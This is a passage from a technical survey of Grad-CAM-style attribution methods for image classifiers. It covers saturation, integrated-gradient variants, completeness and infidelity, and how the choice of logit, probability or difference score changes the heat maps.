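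DiffCAM located objects in ImageNet photographs about as well as its best competitor. On a ResNet-50, the overlap with the annotated object (intersection over union) was 0.534 for DiffCAM, 0.528 for Grad-CAM and 0.535 for LayerCAM, which multiplies activations by their own positive gradients. On Inception-v3, it was 0.583 for both DiffCAM and LayerCAM and 0.524 for Grad-CAM. Like the earlier localisation results, these figures do not measure whether the maps explain the classifier.

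DiffCAM can highlight features that have no effect on the model's score. Suppose a head uses only channel 1, the image has pooled features (1, 5), and the references have a mean of (1, 1) with equal, independent variation in both channels. The difference is (0, 4), so DiffCAM gives all the weight to channel 2, which the head ignores. The map correctly shows how the image differs from the references, but that difference doesn't affect the score. Using the reference mean as b in the masking game keeps the head in the calculation, so channel 2 has a gradient of zero and contributes nothing, however unusual its activations are.

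## Integrating from the background to the input

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM take the gradient only at the actual feature map, so their maps are blank if small changes to that feature map no longer affect the score, even when one location accounts for the whole score. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the path from the background to the input. Several methods apply this idea to Grad-CAM, but most still average over locations, so they still credit locations the head does not use.

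### Saturation in the two-location example

If the activations in the two-location example rise to A = (2, 3) and the head remains f(A) = min(A1, 1), the score is 1. It would fall to 0 if A1 were 0. But A1 is far enough above the ceiling of 1 that a small change in it doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero at both locations. The head is saturated, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give (0, 0).

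Integrating from a zero background recovers the credit for location 1. At position α on the path, the first activation is 2α, so the gradient at location 1 is 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 after that. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the difference A1 − b1 = 2 gives location 1 a credit of 1. The gradient at location 2 is zero throughout, so the map is (1, 0), which sums to f(A) − f(0) = 1.

With the background b = (0.5, 0), the first activation starts at 0.5 and reaches the ceiling a third of the way to the input. The credit of location 1 is 1.5 · 1/3 = 0.5, and the map is (0.5, 0). The background already scores 0.5, so only 0.5 of the score remains to explain. Changing the background without integrating would still give location 1 zero credit, because 1.5 times a zero gradient is zero.

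Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the problem with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1), and also compared x = 2 with a baseline of 0. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) repeats the example to show that Grad-CAM violates a requirement called sensitivity. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature receives some credit. (XGrad-CAM's axiom of the same name is different.) Integrated Gradients meets this requirement because it satisfies completeness. Features with the same value in the input and the baseline get zero credit, so the one that differs gets credit for the whole change in score.

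When saturation is only partial, the map isn't blank, so the user can't tell from it that something went wrong. Suppose the head is min(A1, 1) + 0.1 · A2, with A = (2, 3) and a zero background. The score is 1.3, and Integrated Gradients assigns 1 to location 1 and 0.3 to location 2. The gradient at A is (0, 0.1), so HiResCAM gives (0, 0.3). After rescaling, location 2 is fully bright and location 1 is dark, although location 1 contributes more than three times as much.

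A tiny gradient is less of a problem than a zero gradient. If saturation shrinks all gradients by the same factor, rescaling the map restores the pattern, unless the values are too small for the software to represent accurately. Only integration, or another comparison with a distant state, can recover gradients that are exactly zero or have shrunk unevenly across channels.

### Errors from too few steps

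A program must approximate the integral with a finite number of samples, and saturation makes the result sensitive to where they fall. With five equal steps from zero to A = (2, 3) and a sample at the right end of each, the samples fall at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, where the first activation is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Only the first two values are below the ceiling, so the average gradient is 2/5 and the credit of location 1 is 2 · 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1.

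The missing 0.2 comes from the third step. The activation crosses the ceiling in the middle of that step, but the gradient is sampled at the step's right end, where it is already zero. For any odd number of steps m, the estimate in this example is 1 − 1/m, which is about 0.95 with 21 steps and 0.98 with 51. With a single step it is 0, which is HiResCAM's blank map.

Samples at the left ends overshoot by the same amount and give 1.2. The trapezoidal rule averages the two estimates and happens to give exactly 1 here, but it needs one extra sample. Other heads have several kinks at different points of the path, so no rule is exact in general. The completeness check reveals the error, since 0.8 is less than 1.

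In practice, users need only tens of steps. Lucas and colleagues cite a recommended range of 50 to 200. In *Integrated Grad-CAM*, Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021) used 50 steps for their variant and found that results barely changed between 20 and 200.

### Integrated Gradients on the feature map

The most direct variant is IGCAM, the map that follows from the masking game. Hamilton and colleagues call it IG SAM (Integrated Gradient Search Activation Maps) when it is applied to image search.

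1. Run the image through the layers up to the chosen one and store A. Choose a background b of the same size.
2. For each sample α, form the blended feature map b + α(A − b) and run only the head on it.
3. Backpropagate from the score to the blended feature map and store the gradient.
4. Average the stored gradients, separately for every channel and location.
5. Multiply the average by A − b and sum over channels at each location.

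This procedure avoids the stray factor α and does not average over locations. It therefore satisfies all four axioms before any final ReLU is applied, apart from a small numerical error in completeness.

According to Hamilton and colleagues, integration takes about 100 network evaluations, compared with the 5,000 they allowed for methods that switch image regions on and off at random. Each evaluation also takes little compute, because the early layers run only once and only the head runs for each sample. On their image-search benchmark, the credits from integration came close to adding up to the score difference, whereas Grad-CAM's usually did not.

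Working on the feature map also avoids a weakness of Integrated Gradients, which produces poor heat maps when applied to pixels. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to uninformative pixel gradients, since small changes in single pixels hardly affect a well-trained network's output.

Integration is unnecessary for a pooled linear head, because the gradient is constant along the path and a single sample is already exact. At the last layer of a ResNet, integration can change the result only if the explained output has a further nonlinear step, such as a softmax or a cosine similarity. It corrects a larger error in VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, or at an earlier layer of any network.

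Integrated Gradients on pixels gives the same credits for any two networks that compute the same function. Lucas and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not hold for hidden layers. On a feature map, the credits depend on how the network divides the computation between the layers before A and the head, so two networks with identical outputs can have different maps. The same is true of every method in the Grad-CAM family.

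### Integrated Grad-CAM

Sattarzadeh and colleagues interpolate the image instead of the feature map. They start from a black image and brighten it in equal steps until it matches the original. Each step needs a pass through the whole network, which produces a new feature map A_α for the interpolated image, with A_0 for the black image. The map is

L(h,w) = ∫₀¹ ReLU(Σ_c G_α(c) · (A_α(c,h,w) − A_0(c,h,w))) dα

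where G_α(c) is the sum over all locations of channel c's gradients, taken at A_α. Apart from a factor of N and the subtraction of A_0, this is the average of the Grad-CAM maps of all the interpolated images.

In the saturated example, if the feature map grows in proportion to the brightness of the image, from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the summed gradient is 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards. Integrating (2α, 3α) from 0 to 0.5 gives the map (0.25, 0.375). The map is no longer blank, but location 2, which the head does not use, is still brighter than location 1.

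Summing over locations causes this, as it does in Grad-CAM. The formula also loses completeness because it multiplies each gradient by the activation's total change since the black image, rather than by its current rate of change. When the feature map grows linearly, the total change is α(A − b), which reintroduces the extra factor α. Even without summing over locations, location 1 would receive 0.25 instead of 1.

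Applying the ReLU inside the integral causes a further problem. Suppose the total at a location is +1 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second. The two halves should cancel, but the ReLU removes the negative half first, so the location receives 0.5. Removing negative values before integrating also breaks linearity.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues tested the method on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, with a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained on that dataset. Two of their measures compare the map with the object's outline. The first is the share of the map's total brightness that lies inside the object. The second selects the map's brightest pixels, equal in number to the pixels in the object, and measures the share that lies inside it. In a third test, they kept only the 15% of image pixels where the map was brightest and measured the average relative fall in the class score.

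| Network | Method | Brightness inside object (higher is better) | Brightest pixels inside object (higher is better) | Fall in score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 55.44% | 51.70% | 49.47% |
| VGG-16 | Integrated Grad-CAM | 55.94% | 55.60% | 47.96% |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 60.08% | 60.25% | 35.80% |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Grad-CAM | 60.41% | 61.94% | 34.49% |

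Integrated Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM in every column, but only one of the six gains exceeds two percentage points. In that column, Grad-CAM++ reached 55.59% without integration, practically the same as Integrated Grad-CAM. With 20 steps, Integrated Grad-CAM took 54.8 milliseconds per image on the ResNet-50, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

The ResNet-50 gains are also hard to attribute to reduced saturation in the head. If the network ends in the usual pooled linear head and the class score is a logit, the gradients at the last layer are the same at every integration step. The two methods then differ only because the integrated method averages the activations of darkened images and subtracts those of a black image.

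### RSI-Grad-CAM

Lucas and colleagues also brighten a black image step by step, but they multiply each gradient by the change in the activation during that step. Mathematicians call this a Riemann-Stieltjes integral, hence the name RSI-Grad-CAM. The weight of a channel is

w(c) = (1/N) · Σ_(h,w) ∫ ∂f/∂A_α(c,h,w) dA_α(c,h,w)

and the map is ReLU(Σ_c w(c) · A(c,h,w)).

The integral for a single activation measures how much that activation contributes to the change in the output. The integrals over all channels and locations add up to f(A) − f(A_0), whatever path the feature map takes from A_0 to A. In the saturated example, they are 1 for location 1 and 0 for location 2, so the calculation is correct at this stage.

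RSI-Grad-CAM then averages the two credits to get a weight of 0.5 and multiplies the activations by it, which gives the map (1, 1.5). The map sums to 2.5 although the score is 1, and its larger value is at the unused location.

Multiplying by the activations also counts them twice, because the credits already contain the change in activation. As a result, RSI-Grad-CAM does not reduce to CAM on a pooled linear head. For example, suppose channel 1 has activations (4, 0) at two positions, channel 2 has (0, 2), both linear weights are 1 and the background is zero. The score is 3, and CAM assigns 2 to the first position and 1 to the second. RSI-Grad-CAM gives channel 1 a weight of 1 and channel 2 a weight of 0.5, so its map is (4, 1) and the ratio between the positions rises from 2:1 to 4:1.

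Interpolating the image has the advantage over blending feature maps that the network actually produces every feature map on the path, even if only for a dimmed photograph. However, the path through the feature maps is generally curved, which affects how the credit is divided. Suppose the head multiplies two activations, A1 at location 1 and A2 at location 2, that both go from 0 to 1. On a straight path, each receives 0.5. But if the filter for location 1 responds to a dim image and the filter for location 2 only to a bright one, A1 reaches 1 before A2 starts to rise. The score changes only while A2 rises, so location 2 receives all the credit. The division then depends on the thresholds of earlier layers, although it was supposed to describe the head.

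Lucas and colleagues selected 12,525 ImageNet validation images that VGG-19 classified correctly and that contained one annotated object covering less than half of the image. They computed maps at the last two blocks of the network. Their implementation used only activations that were positive, were larger than for the black image and had positive integrated gradients. To make the comparison fair, they used a version of Grad-CAM that keeps only positive gradients.

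The methods differed most clearly in how often their maps were dark. Lucas and colleagues rescaled each map by dividing it by its range plus 10⁻⁸, a constant that prevents division by zero. They called a map dark if its range was smaller than this constant. Grad-CAM produced dark maps when the predicted probability was close to 100%. For a photograph of guitar picks with a predicted probability of 100%, its map was too faint to see. RSI-Grad-CAM and Integrated Grad-CAM did not have this problem.

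This result is weaker evidence about Grad-CAM in its standard form, because the explained output was the softmax probability, which flattens as it approaches 1. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that removing the softmax would also reduce the problem, though saturation can occur in any layer.

The other results were mixed. Keeping only the parts of the image that Grad-CAM highlighted preserved the prediction best at the last block, while RSI-Grad-CAM apparently did slightly better at the block before it. RSI-Grad-CAM placed more of its brightness inside the annotated box than Grad-CAM at both blocks. Integrated Grad-CAM matched RSI-Grad-CAM on this measure at the last block but did worse at the earlier one.

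### Expected Grad-CAM

All the methods so far integrate from one background, so a part of the image that resembles the background receives little credit. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many backgrounds drawn from a dataset. To save time, it samples one random position α on the path from each background instead of integrating along the full path.

Averaging the credits over several backgrounds keeps the axioms. In the saturated example, the backgrounds (0, 0) and (0.5, 0) gave credits of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), which average to (0.75, 0). The background scores are 0 and 0.5, so the averaged credits add up to the input's score of 1 minus the mean background score of 0.25. However, a plain average gives a poorly chosen background as much weight as a good one. Anh (2025) instead weights each background by a fitness score and claims that the result is more stable than Expected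 Gradients.

Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to Grad-CAM's channel weights in *Expected Grad-CAM*. For each sample, they draw a reference image x′ from the data and a random α, and run the network on the blend x′ + α(x − x′), where x is the image being explained. They take the gradient at the chosen layer and multiply it by the feature map of the difference image x − x′ and by a smoothing factor based on random noise. The average over all samples and locations is the channel's weight w(c), and the map is ReLU(Σ_c w(c) · A(c,h,w)), as in Grad-CAM.

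With one black reference image, no smoothing and a feature map that grows linearly, the weight in the saturated example is 0.5 and the map is (1, 1.5), the same as for RSI-Grad-CAM. Using more reference images changes the weight, but a single weight per channel cannot make location 2 dark.

The feature map of the difference image is also not the difference between the two feature maps. For example, a filter might apply a ReLU to the value of a single pixel. If that pixel is 1 in the image and 3 in the reference image, the difference in activation is −2, but the difference image has a pixel value of −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The weights would therefore generally fail to account for the score difference even before the averaging over locations.

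The table compares the methods on the saturated example, with a zero background, a feature map that grows linearly and, for Expected Grad-CAM, no smoothing. The last column refers to the map before the final ReLU.

| Method | What moves from background to input | Where the gradient is taken | Averaged or summed over locations | Map for A = (2, 3) | Axioms that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Nothing | At A | Yes | (0, 0) | Linearity |
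| IGCAM / IG SAM | The feature map | At each blended feature map | No | (1, 0) | Dummy, symmetry, linearity, completeness |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | The image | At the layer, for each interpolated image | Yes | (0.25, 0.375) | None |
| RSI-Grad-CAM | The image | At the layer, for each interpolated image | Yes, after integration | (1, 1.5) | Linearity, if all activations count |
| Expected Grad-CAM | The image, from many reference images | At the layer, at random positions | Yes | (1, 1.5) | Linearity |

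Buono and colleagues compared Expected Grad-CAM with nine other methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, using 19 quality measures and images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO. One measure, infidelity, is the mismatch between the credits and the actual changes in score when the input changes. On VGG-16 with ImageNet images, Expected Grad-CAM had the lowest infidelity, at 4.99, followed by HiResCAM at 5.73. Grad-CAM scored 8.12, and Integrated Grad-CAM had the highest infidelity of all ten, at 8.92. On this measure, dropping the average over locations, as HiResCAM does, helped considerably, but integrating while keeping the average, as Integrated Grad-CAM does, did not.

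These numbers may be unreliable. The rows for Integrated Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM are identical in seven of eight columns, which looks like a copying error. The pixel flipping test removes pixels in order of importance. The table marks lower values as better for this test, but Expected Grad-CAM has the highest value, 62.39, compared with 55.36 for Grad-CAM. The text still cites the test as evidence for Expected Grad-CAM. Either the table marks the wrong direction as better, or Expected Grad-CAM came last on this test.

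### Completeness and infidelity

Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the work, *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In the abstract, they claim to derive the weights that minimise infidelity and to prove that completeness is necessary and sufficient for minimising it. They conclude that methods based on SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradients over noisy copies of an image, are "provably suboptimal" because they violate completeness.

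The main text of the 2024 preprint has no such theorem. It introduces completeness in a definition, as a condition the attribution "must" satisfy, and presents SmoothGrad as a special case of its smoothing. The formula and measurements described above come from the preprint, and the claim of necessity and sufficiency comes from the 2026 paper.

Infidelity comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). Let δ be a perturbation, meaning the amounts subtracted from the inputs, and let φ_i be the explanation's value for input i per unit of change. The explanation predicts that the score will fall by Σ_i δ_i · φ_i. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

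infidelity = average over δ of [Σ_i δ_i · φ_i − (f(x) − f(x − δ))]²

Here x can be an image or, for a head, a feature map. In the saturated example with a zero background, the three possible removals are location 1, location 2 and both. The table shows the fall in score that each division of credit predicts for each removal, and the division's infidelity if all three removals are equally likely.

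| Credits | Location 1 removed (true fall 1) | Location 2 removed (true fall 0) | Both removed (true fall 1) | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5), equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.167 |
| (0, 1), all to the unused location | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| (0, 0), single gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |

The credits in each of the first three rows add up to 1, so all three maps are complete. Yet the third map's infidelity is as high as a blank map's. Completeness with respect to one background therefore doesn't guarantee low infidelity when the perturbations also remove individual locations.

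A sufficiency theorem needs a stronger condition, which the formulas in the preprint suggest. Suppose each perturbation δ has its own explanation φ_δ, such as the average gradient on the straight line from x − δ to x. Suppose also that each explanation is complete for its perturbation, so that Σ_i δ_i · φ_δ,i = f(x) − f(x − δ). The goal is to combine these explanations into a single explanation φ with minimum infidelity.

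Let M be the average of δδᵀ, the matrix of products of the perturbation's entries. It must be invertible, which means that the perturbations vary in enough independent directions. Ordinary least squares then gives the minimum as

φ = M⁻¹ · average of δ · (f(x) − f(x − δ))

By completeness, the fall in score can be replaced by Σ_i δ_i · φ_δ,i, which yields

φ = M⁻¹ · average of δδᵀφ_δ

The preprint's weighting has this form, with extra smoothing. The combination is therefore optimal if completeness holds for every perturbation.

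Completeness is also necessary if the same formula has to be optimal for every distribution of perturbations the user might choose. If the separate explanations are not complete, each has an error e(δ), and the combination is still optimal as long as the average of δ · e(δ) is zero. Errors of opposite sign could cancel in this average for one particular distribution, but not for every distribution.

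The combined explanation need not itself be complete. Suppose the head outputs the smaller of two activations, both equal to 1, with a zero background. Removing location 1, location 2 or both lowers the score by 1. If the three removals are equally likely, least squares gives credits of (2/3, 2/3), with an infidelity of 0.111. These credits add up to 4/3, although the score is 1. The complete division (0.5, 0.5) has a higher infidelity of 0.167.

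Giving the removal of everything a weight far larger than the others forces the credits to add up to the score. Hamilton and colleagues use a weight of 10⁸ in their sampling method for fair credits. In the example, this weighting changes the result to (0.5, 0.5), the Shapley values.

Minimum infidelity therefore depends on the set of perturbations. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that different familiar methods, including the Shapley value, are optimal for different sets. As the perturbations shrink towards zero, the optimal explanation becomes the gradient. In the saturated example, the gradient is the blank map, which correctly predicts that tiny changes will have no effect.

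### The objection that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient

In *Soft Local Completeness*, a 2025 paper for the computer-vision conference ICCV, Haddad, Barkan and colleagues argue that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. They argue it is not sufficient because anyone can make a map complete afterwards by multiplying it by the score difference and dividing it by its own sum. This works even for a map with the same value everywhere, which explains nothing.

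FullGrad shows that credits can be complete but uninformative. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the method makes gradient credits complete by adding the contributions of the network's biases. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit and the whole score of 1 is credited to the constant 1 at the output.

Haddad and colleagues argue that completeness is not necessary, because some well-regarded methods are not designed to be complete and still do well in objective tests and sanity checks. This half of the argument is weaker because it depends on whether those tests measure faithfulness, and some of them give heat maps higher scores simply for being brighter.

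They instead require completeness for parts of the map as well. They mask random patches of an image with black and compare the total credit of the visible part with the masked image's score minus a black image's score. Suppose a network gives a photograph of an owl a score of 0.8, and gives the same score to three versions that each have a different area around the owl blacked out. If the credits of the visible part must add up to 0.8 in every version and none is negative, all the credit has to lie in the part that is visible in all of them.

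Real networks seldom allow an exact solution. In the example where the score is the smaller of two activations, each location alone scores 0 and both together score 1, so no pair of credits fits all three cases. Haddad and colleagues' method, SLOC, therefore minimises the squared gaps between the summed credits and the scores over many masks, with a term that favours smooth maps. It needs only forward passes through the network.

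The squared gap is similar to infidelity, except that infidelity checks the credits of what a perturbation removes, while SLOC checks the credits of what a mask keeps. If the whole map is complete, the kept and removed credits add up to the full score difference, so the two errors are equal in size. SLOC also divides each squared gap by the number of visible pixels.

The theorem and the objection are therefore compatible. Haddad and colleagues reject a single sum over the whole map as a test of quality. Buono and colleagues relate completeness to the minimum of one error measure, and the sufficiency argument requires completeness for every perturbation in the set. A flat map that passes the single-sum test fails this stronger condition once the perturbations include removing individual parts.

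They do disagree about how much completeness matters. The 2026 title calls it "the Key to Faithfulness", which follows from the theorem only if faithfulness means low infidelity. Infidelity is an average of squared completeness errors, so completeness unsurprisingly minimises it. Someone who judges explanations by other tests, as Haddad and colleagues do, has no reason to accept the conclusion.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the final heat map is complete. It applies to the explanation φ, which the preprint's method then averages over locations, multiplies by the activations and passes through a ReLU.

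A complete sum does not guarantee lower infidelity on a real network. In a benchmark by Kowsar (2026), the infidelity on a ResNet-50 was 0.083 for Integrated Gradients, 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.075 for SmoothGrad, each with a spread of ±0.17. Integrated Gradients had the highest value even though it is the only one of the three that is complete by design, but the differences are tiny compared with the spread. This is compatible with the theorem, since Integrated Gradients is complete for the path from its own baseline and not for every perturbation that a benchmark might apply.

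## Which output score is differentiated

A credit depends on both the background that replaces the signal and what the class score is compared with. Most examples so far have explained a single class's logit, which in effect compares it with zero. A user can instead explain the class's softmax probability, or the difference between its logit and another class's. These scores can give different maps for the same network and image.

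### The same prediction with three scores

Suppose a classifier chooses between zebra and horse. Activation A1 at location 1 responds to stripes, and A2 at location 2 responds to the shape of a horse's head, which zebras share. The logits are

zebra: y1 = A1 + A2

horse: y2 = A2

With A = (2, 3), the zebra logit y1 is 5 and the horse logit y2 is 3. The activation-times-gradient map for the zebra logit is (2, 3), so location 2 is brighter. This map describes y1 correctly, but location 2 also adds 3 to the horse logit, so it does not affect the choice between the two classes. The difference y1 − y2 equals A1, and its map is (2, 0). Grad-CAM gives the same maps if the two activations are in separate channels and the head sums each channel over all locations.

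Both maps satisfy the dummy axiom, because location 2 affects the zebra logit but not the difference. The axioms apply only once the user has chosen a score.

The softmax probability of the zebra depends only on the difference. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(y1) gives

p = e^(y1) / (e^(y1) + e^(y2)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(y1 − y2)))

The derivative of this function with respect to y1 − y2 is p(1 − p), so by the chain rule

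∂p/∂A = p(1 − p) · ∂(y1 − y2)/∂A

In the example, p is 0.88 and p(1 − p) is 0.105, so the probability map is (0.21, 0), which has the same pattern as the difference map. Integrating from a zero background gives (0.38, 0), because both logits are zero there and the probability rises to 0.88 from 0.5, not 0.

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the network becomes more confident. The gradient of the probability is 0.0099 times the gradient of the difference at p = 0.99, and about 0.0001 times at p = 0.9999. The factor is the same for every channel and location, so rescaling the map restores the pattern unless the numbers become too small for the software to handle. The shrinking factor explains the dark maps that Lucas and colleagues found for very confident predictions.

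### Probabilities with many classes

With more than two classes, let k be the class to be explained and j any other class. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of the probability, which can be written as

∂p_k/∂A = p_k · Σ_(j≠k) p_j · (∂y_k/∂A − ∂y_j/∂A)

Cai proves the corresponding result for heat maps. If L_k is the Grad-CAM map of logit k before the ReLU, the map of the probability is

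p_k · Σ_(j≠k) p_j · (L_k − L_j)

Several lines of the proof have the two gradients in the wrong order, but the final formula is correct. The result also holds for HiResCAM. The probability map is therefore a sum of difference maps, each weighted in proportion to the rival class's probability.

Cai illustrates this with a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog. On a ResNet-18, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer, while the probability map did not, because it subtracts the boxer's map. The probability map failed on another photograph, which the network classified as "axolotl" with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Single-precision arithmetic rounds such a number to exactly 1. The logit map still highlighted the animal.

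Using the logarithm of the probability does not solve this problem. Its gradient is the probability's gradient divided by p_k, which hardly changes anything when p_k is close to 1. For a method that takes a single gradient, the division cannot change the pattern at all. Lerma and Lucas nevertheless found barely visible differences between the two scores for Grad-CAM, and larger ones for RSI-Grad-CAM, where p_k varies along the path.

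Dividing by 1 − p_k as well does solve it. The result is the gradient of the log-odds, log(p_k/(1 − p_k)), which equals

∂y_k/∂A − Σ_(j≠k) (p_j/(1 − p_k)) · ∂y_j/∂A

The weights of the other classes add up to 1 however confident the network is. In exact arithmetic, the log-odds map has the same pattern as the probability map, but it does not fade. Computing the log-odds directly from the logits avoids the rounding problem.

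### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax is shift-invariant, meaning that adding the same amount t to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, because e^t cancels from the numerator and denominator. The amount t can be a constant or any function of the feature map. If t varies with the feature map, its gradient changes the heat map of every logit.

In the zebra example, subtracting A2 or A1 from both logits gives three classifiers that always make the same predictions.

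| Added to both logits | Zebra logit | Horse logit | Zebra probability | Map of the zebra logit | Map of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 0.88 | (2, 3) | (2, 0) |
| −A2 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| −A1 | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | (0, 3) | (2, 0) |

In the last row, the logit map gives all the credit to the location that cannot separate the classes.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied this to a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. They summed all channels at the top-left location of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. This left the probabilities and the heat maps computed from them unchanged, but moved the logit heat maps to the top-left corner, whether the class to be explained was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Further training would not undo the change, because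 the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

Standard Grad-CAM should not have produced exactly this result. The added function has the same gradient in every channel at the corner and zero gradient elsewhere, so averaging over locations raises all channel weights by the same amount. This brightens each location in proportion to its total activation, rather than brightening the corner specifically. The activation-times-gradient map would show a bright corner. Lerma and Lucas do not explain the discrepancy, but the logit map changes with either method.

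If the logits can contain an arbitrary function common to all classes, it is unclear why their gradients usually look sensible. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) raises this as an open question about gradients with respect to the input pixels.

The gradient of the usual loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These differences add up to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes a channel's average weight over all classes in the last linear layer. With 1,000 classes and randomly initialised weights, that average starts close to zero. The logits of an ordinary network should have little in common unless someone deliberately adds a shared component.

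### CALM's case against the logit

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) uses shift invariance to argue that CAM breaks the basic axiom that two networks computing the same function should have the same map. Adding the same constant to every class's activation map leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the normalized map. For example, removing negative values and dividing by the maximum turns a map with values (−1, 0, 3) into (0, 0, 1). If 2 is added everywhere first, the map becomes (1, 2, 5), and the same steps give (0.2, 0.4, 1).

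Min-max normalisation removes this difference, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, but it cannot remove a shift that varies between locations. Such a shift can also affect Grad-CAM at an earlier layer, whereas a constant has no effect there because its gradient is zero.

Kim and colleagues also object that CAM breaks completeness, since the normalised map does not add up to the probability. That is true, but before normalisation the mean of the map is exactly the logit (apart from any bias), so the objection applies only if the goal is to explain the probability. Their remaining objection, about sensitivity, is that normalisation sets negative or minimum values to zero even if the prediction depends on those locations.

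An alternative, class activation latent mapping (CALM), changes the network so that the class probability itself is a sum over locations. One branch estimates how likely each location is to contain the decisive cue, and another estimates the class probabilities given a cue at that location. Multiplying the two gives the location's credit for a class. Suppose the cue is at location 1 with probability 0.7 and at location 2 with probability 0.3, and the probability of zebra is 0.9 given the first location and 0.5 given the second. The credits are then 0.63 and 0.15, and the total probability of zebra is their sum, 0.78.

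The credits no longer depend on logits, but location 2 still receives credit even though it does not distinguish between the two animals. Subtracting the horse's map, (0.07, 0.15), removes that credit and leaves (0.56, 0). Kim and colleagues call such a difference a counterfactual attribution.

"Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution" tested these differences on photographs of birds, using 191 pairs of species that differ in at most three body parts. The score measures how well the absolute difference between the two species' maps picks out the pixels of those parts. CALM scored 34.3% with its better training procedure and 27.3% with the other, compared with 29.6% for CAM and 15.7% for Integrated Gradients. However, the CAM maps were normalised separately before the subtraction, so the result did not show the difference between the two logits. Subtracting the raw maps would have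 been a fairer comparison.

CALM also requires retraining, and on ImageNet the classification accuracy of the better variant was 70.4%, compared with 74.5% for the ordinary network.

### A separate sigmoid head for the heat map

*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, British Machine Vision Conference, 2025) describes two distortions. In additive logit shift, adding an amount Δ to one channel's weight for every class leaves the probabilities the same but changes the class activation map by Δ times that channel. In sign collapse, subtracting a large amount turns positive weights negative, and the ReLU removes the regions they highlighted. Both are cases of shift invariance, with opposite signs of Δ.

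To fix this, they train another head for the heat map, with the same architecture as the original head but new weights, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The new head ends in a sigmoid for each class, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which turns a logit into a probability without using the logits of other classes. Each output learns to distinguish its class from all the others. Since each image is a positive example for only one class, the loss weights positive examples by 1 − 1/C and negative ones by 1/C, where C is the number of classes.

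Adding t to a sigmoid's logit does change its probability, so the logit has a meaningful zero point, where the probability is 0.5. At test time, Oh and Noh use the original head to choose the class and the sigmoid head to compute the map. They remove all negative channel weights from the map.

The table shows their results for Grad-CAM. Average drop is the relative fall in the class probability after multiplying the image by its heat map.

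| Test | Network | Original head | Sigmoid head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop, birds (lower is better) | VGG-16 | 38.88% | 35.66% |
| Average drop, birds (lower is better) | ResNet-50 | 46.38% | 19.07% |
| Average drop, cars (lower is better) | VGG-16 | 56.10% | 9.96% |
| Average drop, cars (lower is better) | ResNet-50 | 29.53% | 3.66% |
| Top-1 localisation, ImageNet (higher is better) | VGG-16 | 37.04% | 44.68% |
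| Top-1 localisation, ImageNet (higher is better) | ResNet-50 | 41.14% | 40.34% |
| Top-1 localisation, ImageNet (higher is better) | InceptionV3 | 34.57% | 33.72% |

Oh and Noh describe the gains on birds and cars as "without exception or trade-offs", but their figures include exceptions. For instance, the average drop for cars rose from 31.45% to 43.58% with CAM on VGG-16.

The large improvements in average drop are also hard to interpret. Removing negative weights tends to make a map brighter, and this test favors brighter maps. The comparison changes both the head and the treatment of negative weights, so it cannot separate their effects. More fundamentally, the map explains a head that did not make the prediction. It shows where the shared features contain evidence for the class, which may differ from the evidence the original head used.

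### DiffGradCAM

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, keep the original network and subtract a baseline from the logit before computing the gradient:

Δ_k = y_k − β

The baseline β summarises the logits of all the other classes in one of three ways.

- Mean: β is the average of the other logits.
- Maximum: β is the largest of them.
- Log-sum-exp: β = log[(1/(C − 1)) · Σ_(j≠k) e^(y_j)], a smooth average in which high logits count most.

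The rest of the calculation is ordinary Grad-CAM, with the pooled gradient of Δ_k as the channel weight. Subtracting any of the three baselines cancels any function added equally to every logit, because y_k and β change by the same amount.

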